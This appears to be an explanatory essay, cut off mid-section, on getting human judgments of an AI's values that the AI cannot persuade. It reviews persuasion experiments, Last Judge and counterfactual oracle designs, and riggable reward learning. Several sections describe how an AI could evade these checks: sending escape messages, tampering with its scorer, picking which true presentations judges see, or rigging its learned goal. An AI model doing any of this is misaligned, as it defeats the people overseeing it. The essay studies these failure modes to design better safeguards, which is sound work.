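# Judging an AI's values without exposure to its persuasion: insulated judges, prior judgments and unexposed panels

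## What human approval of an AI's values is meant to show, and how persuasion weakens it

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems reliably do what people want. Part of that work is judging whether a system's values are good before people give it more responsibility. "Values" here means whatever the system in fact pursues when it gives advice, acts or makes plans. In most proposals the judge is a person or a group of people, and developers hope to get their endorsement, meaning their considered approval of the AI's values, conduct or plans. This method is weak because an AI that can talk to its judges can also persuade them. If it could persuade almost anyone of almost anything, their endorsement would show little except how persuasive it is.

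### Why developers ask people at all

Developers ask people because nobody can write down what people value. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, start from the premise that human values, meaning a full set of detailed preferences, are too complex for simple rules. One reason is that values are hard to separate from facts. Software can apply a rule about gender, for instance, only if it can recognise gender, and they cite a finding that commercial classifiers had error rates of 1% on white men and up to 34% on black women. People can also judge a case correctly without being able to state the rule behind their judgment.

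The alternative is to learn values from people's answers. Developers ask people many questions about which of two actions or outcomes is better, train a model to predict the answers, and then train the AI system to do what that model rates highly. In its announcement of the paper, published under the same title, OpenAI described this as its own hope for aligning advanced systems. The system therefore learns its values from human approval, and people later rely on that approval to check whether the learning worked.

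Irving and Askell did not assume that people's first answers are right, because people have biases, lack specialist knowledge, and face some questions that take more thought than anyone can give them. They suggest aiming for the answer a person would give with all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time to think, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Since no real person can reach that state, the obvious substitute is to give people arguments. Instead of asking "do you prefer A or B?", one asks "do you prefer A or B in light of argument S?" But the AI being judged will often be the one best able to supply S. Irving and Askell also point out that a system trained on human answers might have no notion of truth apart from what people say is best, and so could learn to mislead them without intending to.

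### When approval counts as evidence

Approval is evidence that an AI's values are good only to the extent that the judges would have withheld it if the values were bad. Suppose judges talk with each of 100 AI systems, 50 with good values and 50 with bad ones, and then approve or reject it.

| Chance of approval if values are good | Chance of approval if values are bad | Good systems approved | Bad systems approved | Share of approved systems with good values |
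|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| 90% | 60% | 45 | 30 | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 45 | 45 | 50% |
| 70% | 90% | 35 | 45 | 44% |

When bad systems win approval as often as good ones, half of the approved systems are good, which is exactly what anyone knew before the judges sat down. Starting from a different mixture does not help. If only 20 of the 100 systems had good values, the judges would approve 18 good ones and 72 bad ones, and the share would stay at 20%. In general, approval multiplies the prior odds that the values are good by a ratio:

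odds after approval = odds before × (chance of approval if good ÷ chance of approval if bad)

Persuasion weakens approval as evidence by raising the denominator of that ratio, the rate at which judges approve systems with bad values. Good systems should win approval often, but the closer the rate for bad systems gets to the rate for good ones, the weaker approval is as evidence. The bottom row of the table shows a less obvious possibility. A system with good values might lose some judges by volunteering doubts about its own plan, while a system with bad values keeps quiet. Approval would then be slight evidence against the system that receives it.

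Scott Alexander, in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, gives the same reasoning from the perspective of the person being persuaded. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory and found it obviously correct, then read the rebuttals and found those obviously correct, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on. He got out of this cycle by reading other cranks, who were equally convincing but contradicted one another. He concluded that if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, being convinced is no evidence either way, and a sensible person ignores the argument and keeps the view she already held. He grants that people who never let an argument move them will also never discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

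Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a result close to the 90% example in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They gave 233 participants hypothetical decisions about either money or emotional difficulties, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some participants discussed the decision with a neutral agent that worked for their benefit, and others with an agent that secretly aimed to steer them to a harmful option. In the emotional scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative agent, against 12.8% with the neutral one. Yet 86.4% found the manipulative agent helpful, nearly the same as the 87.1% who found the neutral agent helpful. Using those two figures in the ratio above, a person who began by thinking it 50% likely that the agent was neutral would move only to about 50.2% on hearing "this agent was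 helpful".

The trial tested a weak form of approval, since participants said whether they found an agent helpful and were not told to look for bad motives. In the financial scenarios, 13.2% of those with the manipulative agent mentioned signs of ulterior motives unprompted, compared with none of those with the neutral agent. An auditor looking for such signs would presumably notice them more often, so the trial is best read as a warning about casual approval, such as a developer gets from a satisfaction rating.

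### How persuasive AI systems are in 2026

Whether human approval is becoming weaker evidence in practice depends on how far AI systems can change people's opinions, which researchers have now tested in large experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults each talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The most effective instruction, which told the model to supply facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible.

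The same experiments bear on training by approval. The researchers built a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's belief, and let it pick the best of at least 12 candidates at every turn. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with OpenAI's much larger commercial model GPT-4o. The researchers also checked 466,769 factual claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive systematically made them less accurate, even though nobody had asked the models to lie.

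Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with the best human persuaders they could recruit. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was human or AI. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm and debaters of world championship standard, who prepared in advance and competed for £1,000 bonuses. In the two experiments that included the debaters, AI moved attitudes on UK policy by 13.9 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a chat about a neutral subject. It beat the debaters by 6.0 points, and by 4.1 points after the debaters had practised with a coaching tool. In a separate test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking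 to the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence over the control group, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of the AI's lead seems to come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and the number of claims predicted persuasion whether or not the claims were accurate. People could hardly tell accurate partners from inaccurate ones, since the share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the partner had lied or made things up. For strangers discussing policy online, this comes close to the condition Alexander described.

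A judge who strongly opposes a plan will usually still oppose it after a fourteen-point shift. It matters for judges near the middle, and wherever a modest shift across many people can tip a vote.

### What the persuasion studies leave open

The effects fade, though not entirely. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable by then, and neither was any effect on donations. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports a similar decline in an AI's effect on feelings. Of 1,104 Democrats, some talked to a chatbot for five minutes about how Republicans think about environmental policy, and the rest talked to one about cats and dogs.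 A week later, most of the gain in warmth towards Republicans had gone, and the small remainder was strongest among the most extreme partisans.

The fading of persuasion is less reassuring when a judge has to make a formal decision soon after talking to an AI system. If an evaluator approves the system an hour after the conversation, the approval stands even if her enthusiasm fades months later. The immediate effect therefore matters more for a single decision. The lasting effect matters more for whether people's values drift over years of use, but we can learn little about that from a single conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the change.

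These studies also don't show lasting change in deep values. A person's stance on a UK policy may rest on values, but it can change because she learned a fact. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is the only study here that aimed directly at morality, and it is small. In it, 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated the immorality of everyday wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale, then discussed some of the scenarios with a chatbot that tried to shift their ratings. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight afterwards and to 6.8 two weeks later, while ratings in the control condition did not change significantly.

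The finding deserves attention because the effect did not fade, but the paper's title overstates it. Only 47 people came back, and they rated the same scenarios again, so some may have remembered their last answer. Their views on how severely to punish the wrongdoer hardly moved. The chatbot also pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people are asked again. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. A larger study with new scenarios at follow-up would be more convincing.

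Attitudes are also an uncertain guide to behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), also co-written by Hackenburg, compared eight persuasion strategies and found no reliable correlation between how much a strategy changed attitudes and how much it changed behaviour. In none of these experiments did an AI argue for its own values or ask for more authority, which is the case of most concern, so the figures above apply to that case only by analogy.

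### Three designs that shield a judgment

If the AI's arguments can raise approval regardless of merit, one response is to obtain a human judgment that those arguments have not influenced. People already do this in ordinary life in at least three ways, all of which guard against exposure. Exposure here means contact, directly or through others, with an AI's arguments or messages on the matter being judged.

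An insulated judge is a person who evaluates an AI's values or proposals without receiving its arguments. Similarly, someone buying a used car might have a mechanic inspect it without meeting the seller. The mechanic avoids the sales talk, but he also misses true and useful information from the seller, such as that a garage replaced the gearbox last spring.

A prior judgment is one that a person writes down before exposure to persuasion. For example, a house buyer might note her highest price before the estate agent shows her round. She can treat that price as a rule and refuse to pay more, or she can use it as a point of comparison and ask herself after the visit why she is now willing to pay £20,000 more. The rule protects her better, but the comparison lets her take account of what she learns on the visit, such as that the roof is new. If she uses the comparison, she has to work out whether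 the house or the agent changed her mind.

An unexposed panel is a group of people who have not been exposed to an AI's persuasion, and whose views a researcher compares with those of people who have. Suppose a firm sends half its staff to a software vendor's seminar and then polls everyone on whether to buy the product. The gap between the two halves measures the seminar's effect on opinion, but it does not show whether the seminar informed people or charmed them. Experiments with unexposed panels have the same limitation. The measurement also becomes less accurate if the staff who attended talk to those who did not. This is an example of spillover, in which influence reaches supposedly unexposed people through others, the media or a shared culture.

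The mechanic judges the car. The poll only estimates how far the vendor moved the people who listened, rather than judging the software. The house buyer needs nobody else, but her note is of little use if the agent shows her a kind of house she had never imagined.

### Facts with an answer key and values without one

How much can be achieved by shielding a judge from an AI's persuasion depends on what the judge has to certify. Suppose an AI recommends closing a small hospital and moving its staff to a larger one, claiming that this will reduce deaths from heart attacks. That is a factual claim, which can eventually be checked against the records. But the recommendation also assumes that fewer deaths overall justify longer journeys for people in the countryside, and that is a value judgment that records can't settle.

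For factual claims, an experimenter can measure the two rates that matter for approval, which are how often judges agree with an AI arguing for a true answer and how often they agree with one arguing for a false answer. She uses questions whose answers she already knows. She also needs unaided judges, who answer without seeing any AI argument, as a baseline. If exposed judges are right more often than unaided ones, exposure helped, and the difference in accuracy shows how much.

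The same experiment on values can show only that people's judgments changed. In the study by Teng and colleagues, nobody can look up whether 7.5 or 6.8 was the correct rating for the wrongs in question. If people who heard an AI's case came to like its plan more, they may have understood something that the others missed, or the AI may have manipulated them, and the ratings would be the same either way. Reflective equilibrium defines a right answer in principle, but no experimenter has access to it, and Irving and Askell expect people and cultures to keep disagreeing even in reflective equilibrium.

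Researchers can partly get around this problem by giving an AI bad values on purpose. Sabour and colleagues wrote the bad agent's hidden aim themselves, so they knew which agent was bad and could see how many people found it helpful. This method works for aims that nearly everyone would condemn once they saw them, but it doesn't help where people disagree about what is good, because the experimenter's choice of a "bad" agent is then just another opinion.

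Real decisions involve both facts and values. Irving and Askell imagine an assistant helping someone choose between a holiday in Alaska and one in Bali. One AI objects to Bali because the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and another replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. She needs no argument to know that she likes warm places, but whether she can go to Bali depends on facts she did not have. A judge who hears neither argument keeps her preferences intact but does not find out whether she can go.

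Most experiments on judges and AI arguments use questions with known answers, so they measure how well people recognise true claims under different kinds of exposure to those arguments. The results apply to values only to the extent that people disagree about an AI's values because some of them lack relevant facts.

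## Proposals for judges whom the AI cannot address

A judge cannot directly inspect the results of an AI's plan for the next fifty years. Someone has to predict where the plan would lead and present the prediction in a form that a person can judge, and in most proposals the AI does at least part of that work. Anyone who wants an insulated judge therefore has to decide what the judge should see and who selects it, as well as what to withhold. The main proposals, which come from researchers who were thinking about future systems far more capable than any person, differ considerably on these questions.

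### The Last Judge

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should estimate what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown closer to the people they wish they were, and should act where those wishes agree. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he guesses that it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in Yudkowsky's sense Fred wants box B.

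An AI that acts on such estimates might get them badly wrong, and nobody would find out until it had acted. Yudkowsky therefore considered letting the programmers look at the predicted outcome before they made the launch irrevocable. Alternatively, they could appoint a "Last Judge", a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the outcome and return a single bit, and so could stop the AI but not ask for changes.

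The one-bit limit restricts the judge's influence over the outcome. Yudkowsky thought that programmers who adjusted the outcome until it suited them would in effect be taking over the world, so he let them stop the AI but not steer it. He also saw that stopping it repeatedly is a way of steering, because programmers who reject one version and try another are choosing between futures. He would allow them about three tries, which amounts to 1.6 bits of influence (the base-2 logarithm of 3). Sixteen tries would amount to 4 bits, and he thought anyone who needed that many should rethink the whole strategy. But the limit does not reduce what reaches the judge, who may study the predicted outcome for a month before giving a one-bit answer.

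Yudkowsky's main worry was that a Last Judge gives people in the past a veto over the future. He imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Some would be horrified that federal law had overridden the white voters of each state on slavery. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a mistake if it led to this. Yudkowsky thought any future, however good, would contain something that horrified people today, because moral progress itself would look horrifying to them.

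This worry weakens the judge's rejections as evidence more than her approvals. Suppose a judge rejects 95% of bad futures and, out of shock, also rejects 80% of good ones. If a future had an even chance of being good, her approval would raise that chance to 80%, but her rejection would be almost no evidence that the future was bad.

Shielding the judge from arguments makes this loss worse. Yudkowsky calls an extrapolated wish "short distance" if the person would readily agree once someone explained it, "medium distance" if she would first need extended education and argument, and "long distance" if she would find it incomprehensible. A judge who hears no arguments can recognise only wishes close to those she already has. Everything at medium distance, which would include much of the moral change between 1800 and 2000, will look to her like a mistake.

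Yudkowsky left the question of whether to have a Last Judge to a future theory of how to verify such a system, and warned that the role would be hard to set up safely. Part of the difficulty is that the programmers choose the judge. He imagined terrorists careful enough to build such an AI, and said he would advise them to put many safeguards around the judge. Otherwise they might learn that humanity would end up atheist and be tempted to meddle.

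### An off switch for an idealised judge

Designers could avoid a veto based on past views by giving the switch to a simulated version of the judge who has learned and reflected far more than the real one. In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, Thomas Cederborg objects that no procedure for turning a real person into this wiser mind is objectively correct.

Suppose the designers are mistaken about what a human mind is, so their procedure produces something that derives from Steve's neurons but isn't an improved Steve. This mind understands everything that has happened, including the mistake behind the AI's goal. But it also knows that it did not come from a human, and it feels so uncomfortable about vetoing a human project that it lets the launch go ahead. Giving Steve himself a second veto would not help, because he doesn't see the flaw in the goal. If he did, he would not have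 joined the project.

Designers might try to guard against this by accepting only a mind that approves of the procedure that produced it. Cederborg argues that this requirement favours minds that approve of any procedure that produces minds like themselves. It also screens out minds that understand the procedure's flaws. If the designers built the AI's goal on the same wrong assumption as the procedure, they will have removed the judges who would have objected.

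Cederborg compares the switch to a seat belt, which helps a sensible driver but endangers one who believes it makes crashes harmless. His arguments about extrapolation do not apply to Yudkowsky's original judge, because that judge is a living person. But he also describes simpler failures that could happen with a living judge. A reckless team might remove the judge because it is sure that its goal is correct. A careful team might disable the judge after repeated vetoes if it decided that the vetoes were a malfunction and that a rival was about to launch something worse. If Yudkowsky is right that every future contains something horrifying, a living judge could easily veto repeatedly.

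### A human in the counterfactual loop

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, started from a more practical problem. Machines can make many decisions quickly, and human attention is slow and expensive. His design, counterfactual oversight, has a system act on its prediction of what a human would say if asked, while a few randomly chosen cases really go to a human. It works as follows:

1. When the system needs human feedback on a decision, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a small probability, say 0.001%.
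2. If the coin comes up heads, the system gives a person the relevant context and collects her feedback, which may arrive long after the decision.
3. Whether or not it comes up heads, the system predicts what she would say if it did, and uses that prediction as if she had said it.

A fleet of machines that made 10 million decisions a day would refer about 100 of them to people. With so few cases, each can get a slow, careful answer from a committee or, in principle, a whole electorate. Christiano would not reduce the probability of referral to zero, because overseers who never judged a case would forget how and the system needs some real verdicts to learn from.

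The coin that selects which cases a person checks has to be unpredictable. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano points out that if the system cannot tell in advance which cases will be checked, it cannot notice any difference between those cases and the rest. A system that behaves well on the checked cases must therefore behave well on the others. This is an advantage over ordinary training, in which developers collect examples first and the world then changes.

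The guarantee is weaker for rare disasters. Suppose the same fleet makes a terrible decision once in every million. It would make 3,650 of them in a year, but reviewers checking 100 cases a day would have only about a 4% chance of seeing even one that year, even though the checked and unchecked cases were alike.

Counterfactual oversight doesn't insulate the judge by itself, either, because she sees whatever context the system gives her. If that includes the AI's recommendation and its reasons, the system will learn to predict, perhaps very accurately, what a persuaded person would say. To get an unpersuaded verdict, someone else has to prepare the context. In the hospital closure case from the previous section, officials could compile the journey times, death rates and costs, and the judges would never read the AI's recommendation. The officials would then decide what the judges know, and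 the AI could still influence the judges by persuading the officials.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed a system that gains nothing from manipulating the people who read its answers. An Oracle here is an AI that can only answer questions. Even if it is perfectly confined, it can affect the world through what people do after reading its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst case, in which at least one possible answer would lead people to release the system, and release would bring the highest possible reward. Any capable Oracle trained to maximise reward would then give that answer.

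Its operators could switch it off before anyone read the answer, so that it never received the reward for escaping. But then it would have no incentive to answer correctly either. Their solution is to reward it only on occasions when nobody reads what it wrote:

1. The Oracle gives an answer, *o*, to a question about some measurable quantity, *F*, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. On a few random occasions, which they call erasure events, no person ever sees the answer. An automated system waits for the real value of *F* and rewards the Oracle according to how close it was.
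3. On all other occasions the Oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

In symbols, with *I* equal to 1 in an erasure event and 0 otherwise:

reward = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

*S* is a proper scoring rule, so the Oracle gets its best expected score by reporting the true expected value of *F*. One example is −(*F* − *o*)². If the profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, an answer of 6 has an expected score of −4 and an answer of 8 has an expected score of −8. Only erased answers are scored, so the best answer is the expected value of *F* in a world where nobody reads it. A message meant to persuade people to release the Oracle gets no reward if they read it and a bad score if they don't.

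Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a toy problem with 26 fictional companies. Each company had a fixed profit if nobody saw the Oracle's prediction. If people saw it, the profit became 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction, as if investors had reacted to it. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the Oracle publicly predicted 6. They trained a small neural network only on cases where the prediction was erased. Its error in predicting the fixed profits fell to zero, but its error in predicting profits after a public prediction did not.

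So the users get a slightly wrong answer about their own world, 6 instead of 7.8. Rewarding the Oracle for accuracy about the public outcome would be worse. By the same formula, it would do best to predict 10.5, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5, and that prediction would come true only because people believed it.

The same reasoning applies when the Oracle predicts human approval. Suppose officials ask it what share of a panel will endorse the hospital closure. If its reward depends on the public vote, it might predict 80% and win the closure a few votes by doing so. If its reward depends on erased cases, it has to predict how a panel would vote without seeing its prediction. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a post on the Alignment Forum, treats counterfactual oversight as the same design applied to predicting people.

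According to that post, the people who supply the verdict must do so without any influence from the Oracle, though they may read the question it received. The panel therefore sees the question and any background included with it. The AI can still influence the panel through whoever writes the question and chooses the background, or through anything the panel members heard beforehand.

The design has practical limits that matter more for values than for profits. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people test the treatment whenever an erasure occurs. Likewise, an Oracle could predict whether people will still endorse a reform after living with it for twenty years only if people sometimes adopted the reform without reading the prediction and the scorer waited twenty years.

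Users must also avoid repeating a question after its answer is erased. If they put it to a second Oracle, the first may predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. In *Oracle paper*, a discussion of the paper, one reader suggested that the Oracle should assume that all its future answers will go unread. The reply was that the Oracle would then base every answer on a very unlikely world, in which a frustrated user had asked many times and never got a response.

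Later work loosened some of the design's requirements. Responding to a question from Christiano, Armstrong argued in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019) that the design doesn't need a reward function and can work with a system that only predicts its next observation. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which erasures happen only in the system's planning model, so users don't need to hide real answers.

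### Judges who see only small pieces

Christiano and William Saunders, another alignment researcher, discussed a different protection, low-bandwidth oversight, in which each judge sees only a small piece of a problem, too small to carry a persuasive case. One judge might say only whether a forty-minute ambulance journey is much worse than a twenty-five-minute one. Other people would answer other small questions, and no judge would have to decide whether to close the hospital.

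Armstrong and O'Rourke apply a similar restriction to the AI's answers, and their arithmetic shows why small messages are safer. An Oracle that can send only 5 bits has 32 possible messages, so a careful person could read them all in advance and strike out any that looked dangerous. With 10 bits there are 1,024. The AI messages that beat expert debaters in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were hundreds of words long, and nobody could check every possible message of that length.

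But answers that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe two Oracles that each supply half of a 10-bit answer. If nobody can verify the first half before receiving the second, the Oracles can each send half of a dangerous message. To prevent this, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose parts people can check one at a time. This works for a calculation but is harder for a value judgment, because a panel has no independent way to check whether a partial answer was right.

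Low-bandwidth oversight has the same weakness when someone divides the question among judges. If the AI divides it, it can ask one judge about journey times and another about survival rates, and ask nobody about the village that loses its largest employer. Every judge would answer sensibly, but their combined answers would still be misleading. Even an honest division can lose a concern such as keeping a community together, which may not appear in any single piece.

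### Whether hiding the argument removes the incentive to manipulate

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, hiding the answer completely removes the system's incentive to influence the world through it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) diagrams this with two copies of the world, the actual one and one in which nobody reads the answer. The reward depends only on the second copy, so the system cannot increase it by influencing the actual world. Formal work on "uninfluenceable" learning, in which what the system learns depends only on facts about the world, extends this idea to systems that learn their goals.

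The result depends on the Oracle's objective counting only the current episode, meaning one question, its answer and any reward. Suppose that a perfect answer earns 1 point, an escape message earns 0, and erasure happens in 1% of episodes. Sending an escape message then loses the Oracle 0.01 points on average, with no gain to offset the loss if only this episode counts. If later episodes also count, and release would be worth 1,000 points in them, sending the message is worthwhile once its chance of working exceeds about 1 in 100,000. If erasure happened in only 0.001% of episodes, a chance of 1 in 100 million would be enough. Rare checks save human labour, but they also reduce what a system whose objective extends beyond the episode loses by attempting manipulation.

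*Underspecification of Oracle AI* distinguishes whether an Oracle predicts a world that its prediction doesn't affect from whether it chooses each prediction for that episode alone. Hiding the Oracle's answers ensures only the first.

In *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, Michaël Trazzi argued that a sufficiently intelligent Oracle would understand that an almost identical version of itself will soon face a similar question. If it wants that version to succeed, it still has a reason to escape. Commenters replied that this depends on how the Oracle makes decisions, since one that counts only what its own answer causes within the episode has no reason to help its successors. A reader in the *Oracle paper* discussion suggested that an Oracle that sends a dangerous message might take its own choice as evidence that similar Oracles have already done the same, and so think it more likely that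 one of them is about to free it. An Oracle that cares only about the current episode could still reason this way, so its objective and the way it reasons about copies of itself both matter.

Armstrong's general defence, repeated in that discussion, is that designers write the reward and can make it episodic. But training may not produce a system that pursues the reward as written. The post on online supervised learning lists this among the problems that counterfactual oracles leave unsolved, and its commenters disagree about how serious it is. One described a training method that scrambles a network when it fails and leaves it alone when it succeeds. Over a long run, that method would tend to keep networks that arrange for their own future success. Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a network to reduce its error on the current episode, has no obvious tendency to do this. But another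 commenter thought that systems with aims beyond the current episode might be easier for training to find. Nobody in the exchange had a test that would settle the disagreement.

Trazzi's other main objection is that people still read the answers. Early in training the Oracle's answers are close to random, and it learns only from the few that go unread, so it might happen to produce a message that persuades its readers to release it. Others in the thread thought that random text would almost never be that persuasive, and suggested training the Oracle to a useful standard before anyone read its output. The remaining question is whether the design adds anything to ordinary training followed by deployment. It does add Christiano's random checks, which keep the training cases similar to the real ones after deployment. The replies seem to me stronger than the objection.

 

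The automated scorer is harder to defend. A critic in the same thread argued that the design only moves the difficulty, because someone must now build a scoring system that a superintelligence can't tamper with. People could not catch the tampering, since they have promised not to look at the erased answers. The post on online supervised learning originally claimed that tampering could not happen if the scorer only measured the distance between the answer and the truth, but an author's note added later withdrew that confidence. A system that aims for accuracy behaves the same as one that aims for a high recorded score until the second gets a chance to tamper.

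Influence can also enter through the verdicts that the system learns to predict. If two firms each run a counterfactual oracle on the same market, each firm can hide its own oracle's answers but not the other's, so each oracle learns from a market that the other has already influenced. Similarly, a panel that has heard nothing from one AI may have heard a great deal from another. An oracle that predicts far ahead may also predict that a hostile government or another AI will control the record of verdicts. Accurate predictions of that record would then serve whoever controlled it.

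### When the outcome does the persuading

A judge who hears no arguments may still be persuaded by a picture of the future. Yudkowsky considers a future that treats infants as individuals with their own wishes and lets them develop into something other than human adults. He then asks who would volunteer as Last Judge, to see the weeping parents, read the "sage justifications in moral philosophy" and decide whether to shut the AI down. He doubts that he would get ten such questions right. A judge who reads the justifications is no longer insulated from persuasion, but one who sees only the parents gets just one side of the case.

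An AI can have a strong influence on a judge just by selecting what she sees, even if all of it is true. Suppose an AI can prepare 20 accurate presentations of the hospital plan, each with an independent 10% chance of winning over a particular judge. If it can predict her reactions and show her one that will work, its chance of success is about 88%. Hackenburg and colleagues built a reply-picking model that used a modest version of this technique.

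The people shown in the predicted future can also influence the judge. Residents may sincerely tell the judge's camera that they are happy with the new hospital, but they have lived for years with an AI that favoured the closure. Their contentment is therefore an endorsement by people exposed to the AI's influence, and the judge receives it as if it were a fact about the outcome.

Designers can reduce these problems by fixing the form of the display before the AI makes its prediction. For instance, they could show the judge a random sample of lives, along with statistics chosen in advance. Random sampling prevents the AI from picking the scenes, but it makes rare harms easy to miss. If a plan ruins one life in 100,000, a sample of 1,000 lives has only about a 1% chance of including one. The AI might know where to find such a life, but if the judge lets it direct her attention, it again chooses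 what she sees.

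## Formal models of judgments the AI cannot influence, and what they cost

The designs in the previous section control what reaches a judge, but the AI can still influence the judge through whoever prepares the question or picks the scenes. Other researchers focus on the AI's goal. They study whether an AI can learn what people want in such a way that nothing it does, including persuading them, changes the goal it ends up with. Their mathematical models show when this is possible, and related models show what people give up to get it.

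### Learning a goal and choosing one

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while already pursuing it. An agent here is a program that acts to get a high score, and a reward function is the rule that scores each possible course of events. Developers often have the agent learn this function from people. If the agent learns while it acts, it gains by steering people towards answers that make a high score easier to get later.

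Their example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Becoming a banker is worth 10 and becoming a doctor is worth 1, because success as a banker comes more easily. The child asks either the mother or the father, and the answer fixes the reward function for good. How much the child can control the outcome depends on what it believes beforehand:

- If the child is certain that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can pick its career by picking a parent, and it will ask the mother. This process is riggable.
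- If the child believes that the parents agree but has no idea on which career, asking either of them simply reveals which world it lives in. This process is uninfluenceable.
- If the child thinks all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the chance of hearing "banker" is 50% whoever it asks, so it can't tilt the odds. But in the half of cases where the parents disagree, its choice of parent still decides its career. This process is unriggable but influenceable.

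To define these terms exactly, Armstrong and colleagues describe a learning process as a rule that turns a history, meaning the full record of what the agent did and observed, into a probability for each possible reward function *R*. The process is uninfluenceable if there is a fixed rule linking worlds to reward functions that accounts for all its conclusions:

P(*R* | history) = Σ over worlds of P(*R* | world) × P(world | history)

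The agent's actions can change how much it learns about which world it is in, but they can't change which reward function belongs to each world. The child who considers all four combinations equally likely violates this condition. Suppose it asks the mother and hears "banker". It is now certain of the banker function, whatever the father would have said, so a fixed rule must assign the banker function to the world where the mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor". But if the child had asked the father and heard "doctor", the same reasoning would assign the doctor function to that same world, and no fixed rule can assign both.

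Unriggability is a weaker condition, and it concerns averages. For any history, one can average the possible reward functions, weighting each by its probability:

average(history) = Σ over *R* of P(*R* | history) × *R*

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing its actions. The process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the expected value of this average is the same for every policy:

Σ over histories of P(history | policy) × average(history) = a value that does not depend on the policy

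When the four combinations are equally likely, asking either parent gives an even mix of the banker and doctor functions. With the certain child, asking the mother gives the banker function and asking the father gives the doctor function, so the condition fails.

Riggable learning can lead an agent to act against every goal it might have. Suppose the child is certain that its mother will answer "banker" and its father "doctor", and that it loses 1 point by asking the mother, whichever career is right. Asking the father is worth 10 points under the banker function and 1 under the doctor function, while asking the mother is worth 9 and 0. Asking the father is better under both functions, yet the child asks the mother, because that gets it 9 points as a banker while asking the father gets it 1 point as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes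 this kind of sacrifice, and that for any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions leads the agent to make one.

### Why a fair average is not enough

Their chess example shows how an agent can manipulate an unriggable process. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent gets 1 point if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two reward functions, "white wins" and "black wins", without changing the sides, so that it gets the point if its opponent wins. The agent has a 50% chance of getting the "white wins" function whether or not it makes the swap, so the process is unriggable.

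But the agent gains a lot by swapping. If it plays white and gets a point when black wins, it can score by losing on purpose. Against an equal opponent, it would win about half its games if it tried to win, but it could lose almost all of them if it tried to lose. The designers wanted an agent that plays to win, and this one loses deliberately even though the average goal never changed.

Something similar could happen with human approval. Suppose 50 of 100 people support a plan and 50 oppose it, and an AI changes everyone's mind. Support is still 50%, so an auditor who looked only at the average would find no influence. Any method that compares the average views of exposed people with those of an unexposed panel could miss influence of this kind.

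Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Given a large enough set of possible worlds, any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average goal, and so the same best behaviour. But the counterpart can be strange. For the child with four equally likely combinations, the world in which both parents say "banker" gets a reward function equal to 1.5 times the banker function minus half the doctor function, which neither parent asked for. The theorem therefore gives a designer little assurance that the AI will pursue something people chose.

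### The sealed envelope

The remedy that Armstrong and colleagues propose is easiest to see in three instructions to a new AI:

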